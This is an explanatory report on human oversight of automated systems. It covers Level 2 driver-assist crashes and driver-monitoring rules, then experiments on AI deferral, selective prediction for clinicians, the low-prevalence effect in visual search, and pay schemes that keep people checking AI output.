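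The study does not establish that the systems are harmless or useless, because owners use them for only part of their driving. Suppose 10% of a car's crashes would happen on trips with the system on. If the system prevented 30% of those, the car's total crash rate would fall by only 3%, which would be very hard to detect. A 3% rise, from a system that caused 30% more crashes when in use, would be equally hard to detect. The cars were also from model years 2013 to 2019, before hands-free systems with gaze cameras were common.

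Drivers mostly use these systems on highways in good conditions, where crashes are rarer anyway. A fair comparison of crashes per mile with the system on and off would therefore need the same roads, weather and times of day.

Counts of reported crashes are even less useful for comparing manufacturers. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of the event. By the end of 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439, about 85% of the total from all manufacturers, and Ford had reported 35. Tesla may well have more such crashes, but its cars also send crash data to the company automatically, which is how it learned of 83% of the crashes it reported. Ford's data programmes do not transmit whether an airbag has deployed. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an online forum, and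 of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called.

### Earlier Tesla crashes and the 2023 recall

The NTSB had been warning about inattentive drivers in Level 2 cars since a 2016 Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, the first fatal crash of this kind it investigated. At the time, Tesla's Autopilot judged whether drivers were paying attention by sensing force on the steering wheel. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the Williston trip, and the car detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds. In a 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, the driver was playing a game on his phone.

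A steering sensor measures attention poorly because a driver can rest a hand on the wheel without watching the road. After Williston, the NTSB asked six manufacturers to find a better method. Ford was not among them because it did not yet sell Level 2 cars. Ford later used a camera to monitor drivers and limited hands-free driving to mapped highways, two safeguards that the NTSB had wanted from the others. The 2024 crashes therefore show weaknesses in a design that was already better than Autopilot's had been.

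In December 2023, after a NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States and updated their software to add more prominent warnings and other controls on Autopilot. The following April, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was sufficient. A recall of this kind is quick and inexpensive and can change what drivers are required to do, but, as with any reminder, they may still find the least demanding way to comply.

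### Rules in Europe and the United States

The European Union has required a system that warns distracted drivers in new car models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The system must work during manual driving and partial automation. Carmakers that want a top safety rating must also satisfy Euro NCAP, a European programme that tests new cars. Euro NCAP calls for an alert when a driver looks away for three seconds without a break, and another when short glances away add up to ten seconds within any 30-second period. The driver has to look ahead for two seconds to reset the count.

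These rules are stricter than Ford's were, but a driver could still look away for almost ten seconds in a series of glances, look ahead for two seconds and start again. Even counting the brief looks at the road between glances, that driver could look away nearly 80% of the time without an alert. Euro NCAP also requires systems to detect phone use, and tests them with the phone at the sides of the steering wheel and just below the view through the windshield. The NTSB's test placed the phone slightly higher, in the line of sight to the road, so a car could pass the European tests and still fail to detect a phone there.

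The United States had no standard for driver monitoring when the NTSB published its findings in March 2026. The NTSB had asked NHTSA in 2020 to develop one with SAE International, an engineering standards body. According to NHTSA, SAE showed little interest. NHTSA continued its own research, presented early results in November 2025 and told the NTSB that it could develop standards without SAE.

Rules on drunk driving, which might have mattered more in the Philadelphia crash, are also late. A 2021 law gave the government until November 2024 to require new cars to have technology that prevents or limits impaired driving. NHTSA asked for public comments and expected to finish analysing them by November 2026, but had set no date for a rule. A system that stopped the car from starting, or BlueCruise from engaging, would not depend on a drunk driver responding to a chime.

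Investigators also cannot always tell whether a Level 2 system was on. US rules require crash recorders to store speed and braking, but not the state of the automation. In both Ford cases, the NTSB needed the company's help and special tools to read the data, and in San Antonio the main BlueCruise module had recorded nothing about the crash. NHTSA had planned to consider requiring data on the state of the automation but dropped the plan in 2025. The NTSB has now asked for the requirement again. When news of a crash in Fairfield broke in October 2026, the claim that a driving system had been in use came from the driver. Drivers have a reason to blame the car, and some may not know which mode it was in, so their statements need checking against recorded data before the crash counts as evidence about automation.

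## AI that decides the easy cases and passes on the uncertain ones

A driver using Level 2 automation has to watch everything the car does, because the car does not reliably detect situations it can't handle. When work arrives as separate cases, such as medical scans or insurance claims, an employer can instead use deferral, in which an AI system decides the cases it is confident about and passes the uncertain ones to a person. That person no longer has to supervise the AI, but also never sees the cases where the AI is confident and wrong.

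### What the AI leaves for the reviewer

Suppose that 50 of 10,000 scans show a disease. An AI clears 8,000 scans as healthy, and no one reviews them, though 5 show the disease. It sends the other 2,000 to a reviewer. Of those, 45 (2.25%) show the disease, so the reviewer sees a diseased scan about once in every 44 scans instead of once in every 200, and reads 80% fewer scans.

That may still be a good trade-off. Reviewing the cleared scans at a minute each would take 8,000 minutes and find at most five diseased ones. The reviewer might prevent more harm by spending longer on the 2,000 uncertain scans.

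Making sure that the AI keeps to this standard is harder. If the hospital rechecks 400 of the cleared scans at random, it has about a 77% chance of finding none of the five that the AI wrongly cleared. If the AI gets worse and wrongly clears 20, the recheck still has a 36% chance of finding none of them. The hospital relies on a cleared case as it would on an alarm that stays silent, and in both cases a failure produces no signal.

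Deferral raises the share of positive cases in the reviewer's pile only if the AI mostly removes negative ones. Suppose the AI also confidently identifies 40 of the diseased scans and sends those patients straight to treatment. The pile then contains 5 diseased scans in 1,960, or 0.26%, which is a lower share than before the hospital used AI.

### The low-prevalence effect

People miss more targets when targets are rare, so the share of positive cases affects how well the reviewer works. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, demonstrated this low-prevalence effect by asking people to look for a tool in cluttered displays of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe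 trials* (2026) reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too, and that drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare.

In Wolfe and colleagues' data, the miss rate falls by roughly 14 percentage points when targets become ten times as common. If the same held for the scans, a reviewer would miss about 34% of diseased scans at a base rate of 0.5% and 25% at 2.25%. A reviewer who read all 10,000 scans would find 33 of the 50 diseased ones, while a reviewer who read only the 2,000 the AI passed on would find 34 of 45. Better detection would therefore make up for the five diseased scans that nobody looked at.

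The gain is small, though. The AI decides the easy scans, so the ones it passes to the reviewer are probably harder than average. If that raised the reviewer's miss rate by two percentage points, the gain would disappear.

Filtering may also do little to help people detect unusual forms of a disease. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from about 200 million searches in Airport Scanner, a luggage-screening game. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Mitroff, one of the researchers, notes that any particular sign of cancer can be ten times rarer than cancer itself. Such a sign might still be very rare among the cases the AI passes on.

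Part of the effect comes from people becoming more willing to answer that nothing is there, much as people on a long watch become more reluctant to report a signal. Mind wandering may also contribute. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays, with a T in either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about something else. Participants missed more targets when their minds had wandered. In most analyses, the rarity of the target explained little more once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, but they concluded that rarity probably also has some direct effect.

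Another reason for caution is that reports of mind wandering were clearly more common in the low-prevalence group only after displays that contained a T. People could not have known in advance which displays would contain one. Perhaps finding a T made people more likely to say that they had been concentrating. In that case, the misses would partly explain the reports of mind wandering, rather than the other way round.

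The effect is hard to remove. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and others tried seven remedies, including having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly. The only one that increased the detection of rare targets was inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and telling people how they had done. It also increased false alarms, so people may have become more willing to report a target without getting better at recognising one. Deferral also makes targets more common, and has the advantage of using real cases. But a reviewer who gets no feedback may not benefit as much.

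### A fact-checking experiment with five ways of sharing the work

An employer could also leave every decision to a person and show them the AI's assessment. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky compared this with deferral in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026). Participants recruited online in 2024 judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and about 65% of the statements were. Participants could search the internet and earned a bonus for each correct answer.

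The AI was GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model at the time, without internet access. It gave each statement a probability of being true. The researchers calibrated these probabilities so that about 70% of the statements given a probability of 0.7 were true.

In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each, with the AI's probability always on the screen. From their answers, the researchers estimated a function $V(x)$, the chance that a person answers correctly after seeing an AI probability of $x$. An AI deciding alone would choose the likelier answer and be right with probability $x$ or $1-x$, whichever is larger. It should therefore decide the case whenever

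$$\max(x,1-x)>V(x).$$

At $x=0.5$, the AI alone would be right half the time, while people were right 62% of the time. At $x=0.24$, the AI alone would be right 76% of the time, and people who saw that figure would be right only about 73% of the time. The AI and people were equally accurate at about $x=0.33$ and $x=0.69$, so the best policy was to leave statements between those values to people and let the AI decide the rest.

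This calculation assumes that people respond to a given probability in the same way under every policy. They might not if, for example, they work less carefully once the AI has handled the easy statements. In the second stage, 2,000 new participants therefore judged eight statements under each of five policies.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people see its probability for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
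| AI decides confident cases; people judge the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see one of three probabilities, for low, middle or high | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Deferral did better than GPT-4o alone, which would have scored 73.3%, and better than people with the AI's help. Once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its probabilities for the others made no measurable difference. Those probabilities were all fairly close to one half, so people could learn little from them. The three-level version worked as well as exact figures, which suggests that a graded warning doesn't need fine distinctions.

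The predictions were close, but people working without the AI did slightly better than expected. Agarwal and colleagues think this is because the statements the AI was confident about were also a little easier for people. If so, the cases an AI passes to a human reviewer are harder than average for the reviewer too, as the scan example suggested.

The results depend on treating both kinds of mistake as equally bad. In the scan example, missing a disease would usually be worse than recalling a healthy patient, so the AI should need more confidence to clear a scan than to flag one.

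### Why automating beat advising

When the AI was confident, its advice was usually right, and participants would have done better to follow it every time. They often overruled it because they trusted their own findings too much. For example, 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true.

The researchers estimated how people combined the two sources. If two pieces of evidence are independent, and true and false statements are equally common, the correct method is to multiply their odds. Participants behaved roughly as if

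$$\text{combined odds}=(\text{AI's odds})^{0.8}\times(\text{own odds})^{1.6}.$$

Suppose the AI gives a statement a 20% chance of being true, while a participant's own search points to 70%. The correct combined estimate is 37%, so the statement is probably false. The participant's estimate under the formula is 56%, so they mark it true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting people's overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would have added only 0.1. They had not planned this analysis, and it assumes that everyone combines evidence the same way.

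Other people rely on AI too little. In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Krass (2025) interviewed Moehring about a separate experiment with more than 225 radiologists. The AI alone was more accurate than about three-quarters of them, yet giving them its assessments did not improve their average accuracy. These radiologists judged their own ability fairly well but gave the AI's assessments too little weight. They also treated its reading of an X-ray as new evidence, although it was based on the same image they had just examined. When the AI was uncertain, seeing its assessment made them less accurate.

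Participants in the fact-checking experiment also put in less effort when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement it rated as certainly true than on one it rated as 50% likely to be true. People who saw the AI's probability spent an average of 45 seconds on a statement and clicked the search link 37% of the time, compared with 48 seconds and 42% for people who did not see it.

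This looks like complacency, but it did little damage. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the reduced effort noticeably lowered the accuracy of people's own evidence only for statements the AI rated as probably false, where it fell by 2.7 percentage points. Checking less is also sensible when the AI is less likely to be wrong, and the participants' mistake was instead to trust a hurried check over the AI's answer.

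The students in Skitka's study, by contrast, followed an aid even when the gauges contradicted it. But they had several tasks at once, and their aid gave them instructions. The fact-checkers had one task, and the AI gave them a probability to weigh against their own findings. It is therefore hard to predict whether a reviewer will follow an AI too much or too little. Deferral avoids this problem in the cases where the AI is confident, because no reviewer sees them, but that also means no reviewer can catch the AI's mistakes in those cases.

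The best policy also reduced the average time people spent on a statement from 45 seconds to 20, counting the automated statements as taking no time.

### The same task with a 2026 model

Agarwal and colleagues then estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, which they describe as a frontier model of mid-2026. They ran it on 5,000 of the statements and assumed people would respond to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's.

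| | GPT-4o, no internet | GPT-5.6 Sol, with internet |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best policy | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With the newer model, people still review about one statement in seven, but their work adds only 0.4 percentage points to accuracy, compared with 2.3 for GPT-4o. Most of the statements left to them are near the edge of the uncertain range, where the AI is almost as likely to be right as they are. For every 100 statements they review, people would get about three more right than the AI would have. Participants averaged 47 seconds per statement in the first stage, so each additional correct answer would take roughly 27 minutes of work.

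By the same estimate, people who made every decision themselves after seeing Sol's probabilities would score 3.4 points lower than Sol alone.

No one has yet tested these figures with people. Participants might trust a better model more, or find that the statements it is unsure about are unusually hard. The database is also on the internet, so Sol might have found some of the answers there, though its many mistakes suggest it didn't do this often. Some of those mistakes may be errors in the database. The researchers checked 20 of them and judged that in 12 the official answer was wrong or ambiguous. If the same share held for all the mistakes, Sol's real error rate would be around 5%, which would leave people even less to correct.

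### When the AI withholds a prediction from clinicians

An AI can also leave every decision to a person and give advice only on the cases where it is confident. Researchers call this selective prediction. They have usually estimated its benefits by assuming that people who get no advice decide as they would if there were no AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states.

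Each clinician read nine cases based on real patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, a severe difficulty in breathing. A patient might have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination of them, or none. The clinician estimated how likely each condition was and decided whether to give antibiotics, diuretics or steroids, the standard treatments for the three conditions.

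The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw the AI's score for every condition. The remaining 134 saw only some of the scores, and the message "the model defers to you" in place of the rest. Before starting these six cases, they had to confirm that the message did not indicate whether the AI had predicted the condition, and that they should make their own assessment.

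The researchers used the correct diagnoses, not the AI's own uncertainty, to choose which predictions to withhold. They withheld the wrong ones, plus a few correct ones to make the system imperfect. This let them study how people react to an abstention without building a good method for choosing when to abstain. A real system that judged by its own confidence would withhold more correct predictions and show some wrong ones it was confident about.

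The main results cover only the decisions for which the AI's prediction was one of those selected for withholding.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated although the condition was absent | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Not treated although the condition was present | 31% | 41% | 42% |

After seeing a wrong prediction, clinicians more often gave unnecessary treatment and more often failed to treat patients who needed it. Withholding the prediction returned unnecessary treatment to about its level without AI, but clinicians still failed to treat about as many patients who needed it as they did after a wrong prediction. This increase in missed treatment was statistically significant compared with no AI, but the fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. Jabbour and colleagues point out that failing to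 treat respiratory failure may do more harm than treating it unnecessarily.

### Why false negatives rose

Clinicians may have taken the missing score to mean that the AI had found nothing, even though they had confirmed that it did not mean this. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the visible scores drew attention to the conditions they described. A clinician who sees a high score for pneumonia and no score for heart failure may settle on pneumonia when the patient has both.

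Sensitivity ($d'$) fell from about 0.75 to 0.43, so on these figures clinicians became worse at telling which patients needed treatment. Unnecessary treatment stayed at about 40%. This fits misdirected attention better than a general reluctance to treat, because clinicians who simply read the abstention as reassurance should have treated fewer healthy organs as well as fewer diseased ones. The estimates are imprecise, however, so a modest fall in unnecessary treatment could have gone undetected.

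The order of the cases might also have contributed. The cases without AI always came first, and false negatives then rose by about ten percentage points in both groups. Perhaps clinicians became tired or hurried towards the end of a survey that typically took about 20 minutes. A third group that did all nine cases without AI would have shown whether this happened.

Experience with AI may reduce the false negatives that follow an abstention. Among clinicians who said they had never used such a tool in their practice, the false negative rate was 13 percentage points higher after an abstention than with no AI. Among those who had, it was 2 points higher. But the experienced group was older and included more men and a larger share of physicians, and the researchers did not test the difference between the groups for significance because the study was too small.

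### Warning or reassurance

How a reviewer should interpret an abstention depends on which cases the AI decides itself. In the scan example, if the AI decides only the obvious healthy scans, a scan that reaches the reviewer is 4.5 times as likely to be diseased as the average scan, so its arrival is a weak warning. If the AI also decides the obvious diseased scans, a scan that reaches the reviewer is only about half as likely to be diseased as average, so its arrival is mildly reassuring. The reviewer can't tell which of these is true from the message "The model defers to you".

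A designer could tell the reviewer the base rate for the cases the AI passes on. Under the policy that withheld the AI's individual probabilities, Agarwal and colleagues told participants that 57% of the remaining statements were true. Participants did about as well as predicted. The experiment does not show how much the base rate helped, because it had no version without it.

Both groups seem to have noticed the AI's uncertainty. Fact-checkers spent longest on the statements it rated near 50%, and clinicians rated cases as slightly harder when it had withheld something. But the fact-checkers could respond by searching the internet, while the clinicians had only the information in the case. A warning that a case is difficult has limited use if the reviewer can't learn more about it. On a real ward, a clinician could order another test or ask a colleague.

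Showing clinicians only some of the scores may itself cause false negatives. Jabbour and colleagues report that an earlier wildlife-conservation experiment by Bondi and others found that deferral could reduce the harm from inaccurate AI. In that experiment, the AI gave either its whole prediction or nothing. A hospital could test whether partial advice is the problem by asking clinicians to record a judgement on all three conditions before they see any scores. If the scores are drawing attention away from the conditions without them, this should reduce the false negatives.

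Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias. According to The National Law Review (2026), amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others. Awareness may not be enough, since telling Skitka's students that they must verify each prompt did not help. A general warning against relying on AI could worsen the decisions of people who, like the fact-checkers, already trusted themselves too much.

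Neither experiment tested what happens when the reviewer has to wait a long time between cases. The fact-checkers always had another statement to judge, and the clinicians went through nine cases in one sitting. False statements were also common, at about a third of the total. If a reviewer's AI became as good as Sol and the number of incoming cases stayed the same, the reviewer would get fewer than a third as many cases as before and could spend much of the day waiting, like the drone operators. Those waits could undo some of the benefit that filtering has for attention.

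## Time pressure and pay for people who check AI output

Deferral determines which cases reach a reviewer, but not how carefully the reviewer checks them. Reviewers who are short of time or gain nothing by looking longer may accept the AI's answer after a glance. Experiments have varied reviewers' time, their pay and the quality of the AI.

### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

Some genetic tests on a tumour can give false negatives if too few cells in the sample are tumour cells, so pathologists first estimate the percentage. They usually do this by eye, because counting takes too long, and their estimates vary widely. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate this percentage in 20 images, first without AI and again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. A ten-second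 countdown ran for half of the images in each round. The AI was a working system, very accurate on about half of the images but with substantial errors on the rest.

| Average error, in percentage points | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| With AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |

The AI reduced errors overall. The countdown slightly increased errors in unaided estimates, though this effect only just reached statistical significance. Errors increased less with AI, but the difference between the two increases could easily be chance, so the experiment does not establish that AI protects people from time pressure.

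The researchers measured automation bias using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which one kind of genetic test requires. They counted the cases in which someone was on the correct side of the threshold when working alone but moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 38 of 560 estimates (about 7%), 19 with the countdown and 19 without. In another 29 cases, someone moved from the wrong side to the correct one after seeing the AI's estimate. Using the AI therefore slightly increased the number of errors about the threshold, even though it made the average estimate more accurate.

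Time pressure did not make people accept wrong advice more often. When they did accept it, their final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the bias more severe, but they did not test this difference for significance. With only 19 widely scattered errors in each condition, the difference could well be due to chance.

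There is better evidence that people leaned on the AI more when they were hurried. On a scale where 0 means keeping one's first estimate and 1 means adopting the AI's, the average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. But this may have been good judgement. Suppose that a pathologist and the AI are equally accurate when there is no hurry and that their errors are unrelated, so the best estimate gives each a weight of 50%. If the countdown makes the pathologist's errors 13% larger, as it did here, and leaves the AI's unchanged, the best weight for the AI becomes

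$$\frac{1.13^2}{1.13^2+1}\approx 0.56.$$

On these assumptions, a rise of about six points was appropriate. The participants' mistake was to move towards the AI's estimate even when it was worse than their own, though they moved less than when it was better.

The experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI. Someone who judges the same image twice, two weeks apart, will often give different answers, and some of these changes will cross the 25% line. The AI may therefore not have caused some of the 38 errors.

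Rosbach and colleagues also point out that a pathologist's time pressure normally comes from the number of specimens waiting, not from a time limit on each one. A pathologist with a full tray can hurry through the easy slides and spend two minutes on a hard one, which the countdown did not allow. Some of the earlier studies they cite found more dependence on automation under time pressure, and others found less.

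### What a bonus has to be worth

A reviewer with plenty of time may still decide that checking is not worth the effort. If a check costs the worker $c$ and finds an error with probability $q$, a worker who receives a bonus $b$ for each error found gains from checking only when

$$b\ge\frac{c}{q}.$$

If checking an output takes effort worth $1 to the checker, the bonus for finding an error must be at least $10 to make checking worthwhile when 10% of outputs contain an error, and at least $1,000 when 0.1% do. This is much like the threshold for responding to a warning, with the bonus in place of the harm that a response prevents.

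The employer pays a larger bonus less often, so its size does not in itself make checking more expensive. The cost depends on what the employer pays for. Suppose the employer instead pays the worker for every output that ends up correct. A worker who approves everything unread still collects this payment whenever the AI was right, so checking raises the worker's pay only when the AI was wrong. The payment therefore also has to be $c/q$, but the employer now owes it on every correct output. The table assumes that a check costs a dollar and catches every error.

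| AI error rate | Smallest payment that makes checking worthwhile | Total for 1,000 outputs, paid per error found | Total for 1,000 outputs, paid per correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| 1% | $100 | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

Paying per error found looks much better, but it makes income unpredictable. At an error rate of 0.1%, a worker who checks 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of finding no errors and earning nothing. People who need a steady income would want more than $1,000 to accept that risk. The bonus also gives workers a reason to report false errors, so the employer has to verify each report.

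Checking sometimes costs more than the errors it would prevent. If 0.1% of outputs contain an error, finding one costs an average of $1,000 in checks, so an employer who would lose only $200 from each error should not pay for checking.

### The human-AI contracting paradox

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that the pay needed for consistent oversight rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, according to a summary in the school's online publication, Knowledge at Wharton. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. A manager's best choice may then be to delay adopting the AI, run it without oversight and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged, even when a person and the better AI together would do the best work.

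*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) treats this result as a special case of a more general one. Its model assumes that the employer cannot see how hard a worker tries and bases pay only on whether the final outputs are correct. The worker cares only about pay and effort, knows how often the AI is wrong, and decides how hard to try without knowing which outputs are wrong. The model also assumes that checking never turns a right answer into a wrong one and that pay cannot be negative.

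Yin and colleagues prove that if pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs and the worker is indifferent to risk, the expected payment must grow at least as fast as one divided by the AI's error rate. Spot checks don't avoid this, and neither do ordinary test questions with known answers, because a worker who accepts everything the AI produces will pass nearly all of them.

They also prove that even with more elaborate rewards for accuracy, the cost must rise without limit as errors become rarer, but it can rise much more slowly. For a worker who is indifferent to risk, the minimum cost grows as the logarithm of one over the error rate. When errors fall from 10% to 0.1%, that logarithm triples, while the payment under the simple scheme rises a hundredfold.

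Even this rise must depend on the number of outputs staying the same as the AI improves. Suppose a worker has 1,000 outputs with an error rate of 0.1% and receives one prize if all of them are correct. Approving everything unread wins the prize 37% of the time, and checking everything wins it for certain. A prize of about $1,600 is then enough to justify $1,000 worth of checking. That is $1.60 per output, compared with $1,000 per output when each one is rewarded separately. The employer would have to find out whether every output was correct, and one honest mistake would lose the worker the whole prize, so few people might accept such a contract. But the calculation suggests that the most extreme costs come from paying for outputs one at a time.

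The paradox also depends heavily on the assumption that pay cannot be negative. If an employer could fine a worker $1,000 for each missed error, a careful worker would never pay the fine and would need only a dollar per check. The threat of losing a good job or a professional licence works somewhat like such a fine. The paradox should therefore be most severe for anonymous online pieceworkers and less severe for a salaried radiologist, who may also take pride in careful work. But Knowledge at Wharton warns in its summary that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when an AI rarely fails.

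### Planting errors for people to find

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in a small share of the AI's outputs and paying workers a bonus for each one they correct. If 2% of outputs contain a planted error, a $50 bonus makes a check that costs the worker $1 worthwhile, no matter how rarely the AI itself errs. The bonuses cost an average of $1 per output. The employer already knows the right answers for the planted errors, and workers receive moderate bonuses fairly often rather than huge ones almost never.

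This should also make errors easier to notice, since people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. But it works only if workers cannot recognise the planted errors. Otherwise they can correct those and approve everything else unread. Artificial signals in the old clock-test experiments also helped only when they resembled real ones. Yin and colleagues suggest either altering the AI's outputs to imitate its natural mistakes or reusing mistakes that people have already corrected. The employer would also need to remove any planted error that a worker missed, before it reached a patient or customer.

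Knowledge at Wharton instead recommends using AI that is predictably good at some tasks and predictably bad at others. If 90% of an AI's errors fall in a tenth of its outputs, and workers can tell which tenth, the error rate there is nine times the average. A bonus of $1,000 per error found could then fall to $111, at least for those outputs. Deferral relies on the same kind of predictability.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

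If people put in less effort when an AI is better, a better AI might lead to worse decisions. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview, judging only by mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that measured mathematics, so he knew the right answers. According to HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, recruiters worked either without AI or with one that was right about 99%, 85% or 75% of the time, and they knew which.

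Recruiters with the 75% AI spent more time on each application than those with the 85% AI, followed its recommendations less automatically, and made more accurate assessments. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of this difference. They improved on the weaker AI's advice, but their independence reduced their accuracy when the AI was nearly perfect.

Dell'Acqua's theory assumes that a recruiter who makes an effort always gets the right answer. Recruiters always make the effort when the AI is useless and don't need to when it is perfect. With an AI between these extremes, they make the effort only when it leaves enough doubt, so they sometimes follow it when it is wrong. As the AI improves, the accuracy of the final decisions first falls and then recovers.

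In Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, the economist's objection starts from how accurate the recruiters really were.

 He estimates from the paper's regression results that they did little better with AI than without it.

| | AI alone | Recruiters' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75.4% |
| Better AI | 85% | 74.4% |

Just following the better AI would have beaten even the more engaged recruiters by almost ten percentage points. Collins concludes that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

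His figures also suggest that the recruiters with the better AI were still checking its recommendations. Overruling a yes-or-no recommendation either makes a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right, so to fall from 85% to 74.4% accuracy, these recruiters must have overruled the AI on at least 11% of applications, or about five of the 44. Like the fact-checkers who used GPT-4o, they seem to have trusted their own hurried checks over the AI.

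Collins's percentages depend on his assumption about the type of regression, and he is more confident in the results on time and effort than in those on accuracy. In Dell'Acqua's study, the weaker AI's advantage was only just significant, on a measure that took account of recruiters' confidence. Dell'Acqua also described the two systems to recruiters in different words, for instance as performing "well" or "very well", so the wording may have affected recruiters as much as the stated accuracy did.

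Removing the recruiters makes sense only if the employer knows that the AI is better than the recruiters are. Dell'Acqua had test scores to establish this, but a company that hires an engineer never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. Recruiters may also know things about a real job that the AI does not.

### Bonuses for accuracy and for independent work

Dell'Acqua rewarded all his recruiters for performance, so his experiment cannot show whether a different payment scheme would have kept them working. Two other experiments varied the pay.

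Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Thinking Pays Off* that ordinary pay for correct answers encourages people to rely on AI too much. If a correct answer earns six pence and solving a problem takes a penny's worth of effort, a rational worker accepts the AI's answer unless their own chance of being right is at least 17 percentage points higher than the AI's. The researchers therefore offered extra pay for working independently.

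Their 180 online participants had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each one, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could accept the answer or identify the photograph themselves. One group earned a flat rate. Another earned a lower rate plus a bonus for every photograph they correctly identified themselves. A third could earn a larger bonus, but only when the AI's confidence was low. The maximum payment was the same for everyone.

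| | Flat rate | Bonus on every photograph | Bonus when AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per correct answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Extra for solving it oneself | None | 3p | 6p |
| AI answers accepted | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer but hardly changed accuracy. Holstein and colleagues report both changes in accuracy as highly significant, with t-values of about 5 and 6. These values are hard to believe, because with 60 people in each group, differences of about a tenth of a standard deviation should give a t-value of about 0.5, and the usual threshold for significance is about 2. Perhaps the analysis treated its statistical weights as extra participants.

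The targeted bonus had its most useful effect on photographs that people usually identify better than the AI. Accuracy on these rose from 49.9% to 57.3%, though by the same reckoning that could also be chance. The group with this bonus reported a higher mental load and worked more slowly. Multiplying the averages gives about 15.4 correct answers per person in five minutes, compared with 16.3 at the flat rate. The bonus would therefore suit an employer who considers a wrong answer worse than an unfinished one.

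When every photograph carried a bonus, many participants chose to solve the problem themselves and then entered the AI's answer. The rate was 45%, compared with 17% in the flat-rate group. Some must have honestly agreed with the AI, but others told the researchers that they had done it for the bonus, so some of the apparently independent work was pretence.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested a performance bonus on a much larger sample. Their 2,784 online participants checked carbon dioxide figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The bonus had no consistent effect, and a sample this large would probably have revealed a substantial one. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply the right figure for each error they flagged. In terms of the bonus condition, this requirement raised $c$. Participants who had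 been sceptical of AI in an earlier survey caught errors more reliably than those who favoured it.

Changing what reviewers see can also improve their checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried this at Google DeepMind with people who checked sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI checker alone judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and deferring to unaided people raised this to 89.3%. When people also saw the evidence the AI had found, but not its conclusion, accuracy rose to 91.3%. Showing people the AI's verdict and confidence led them to rely on it too much. The evidence stopped helping as people became more practised.

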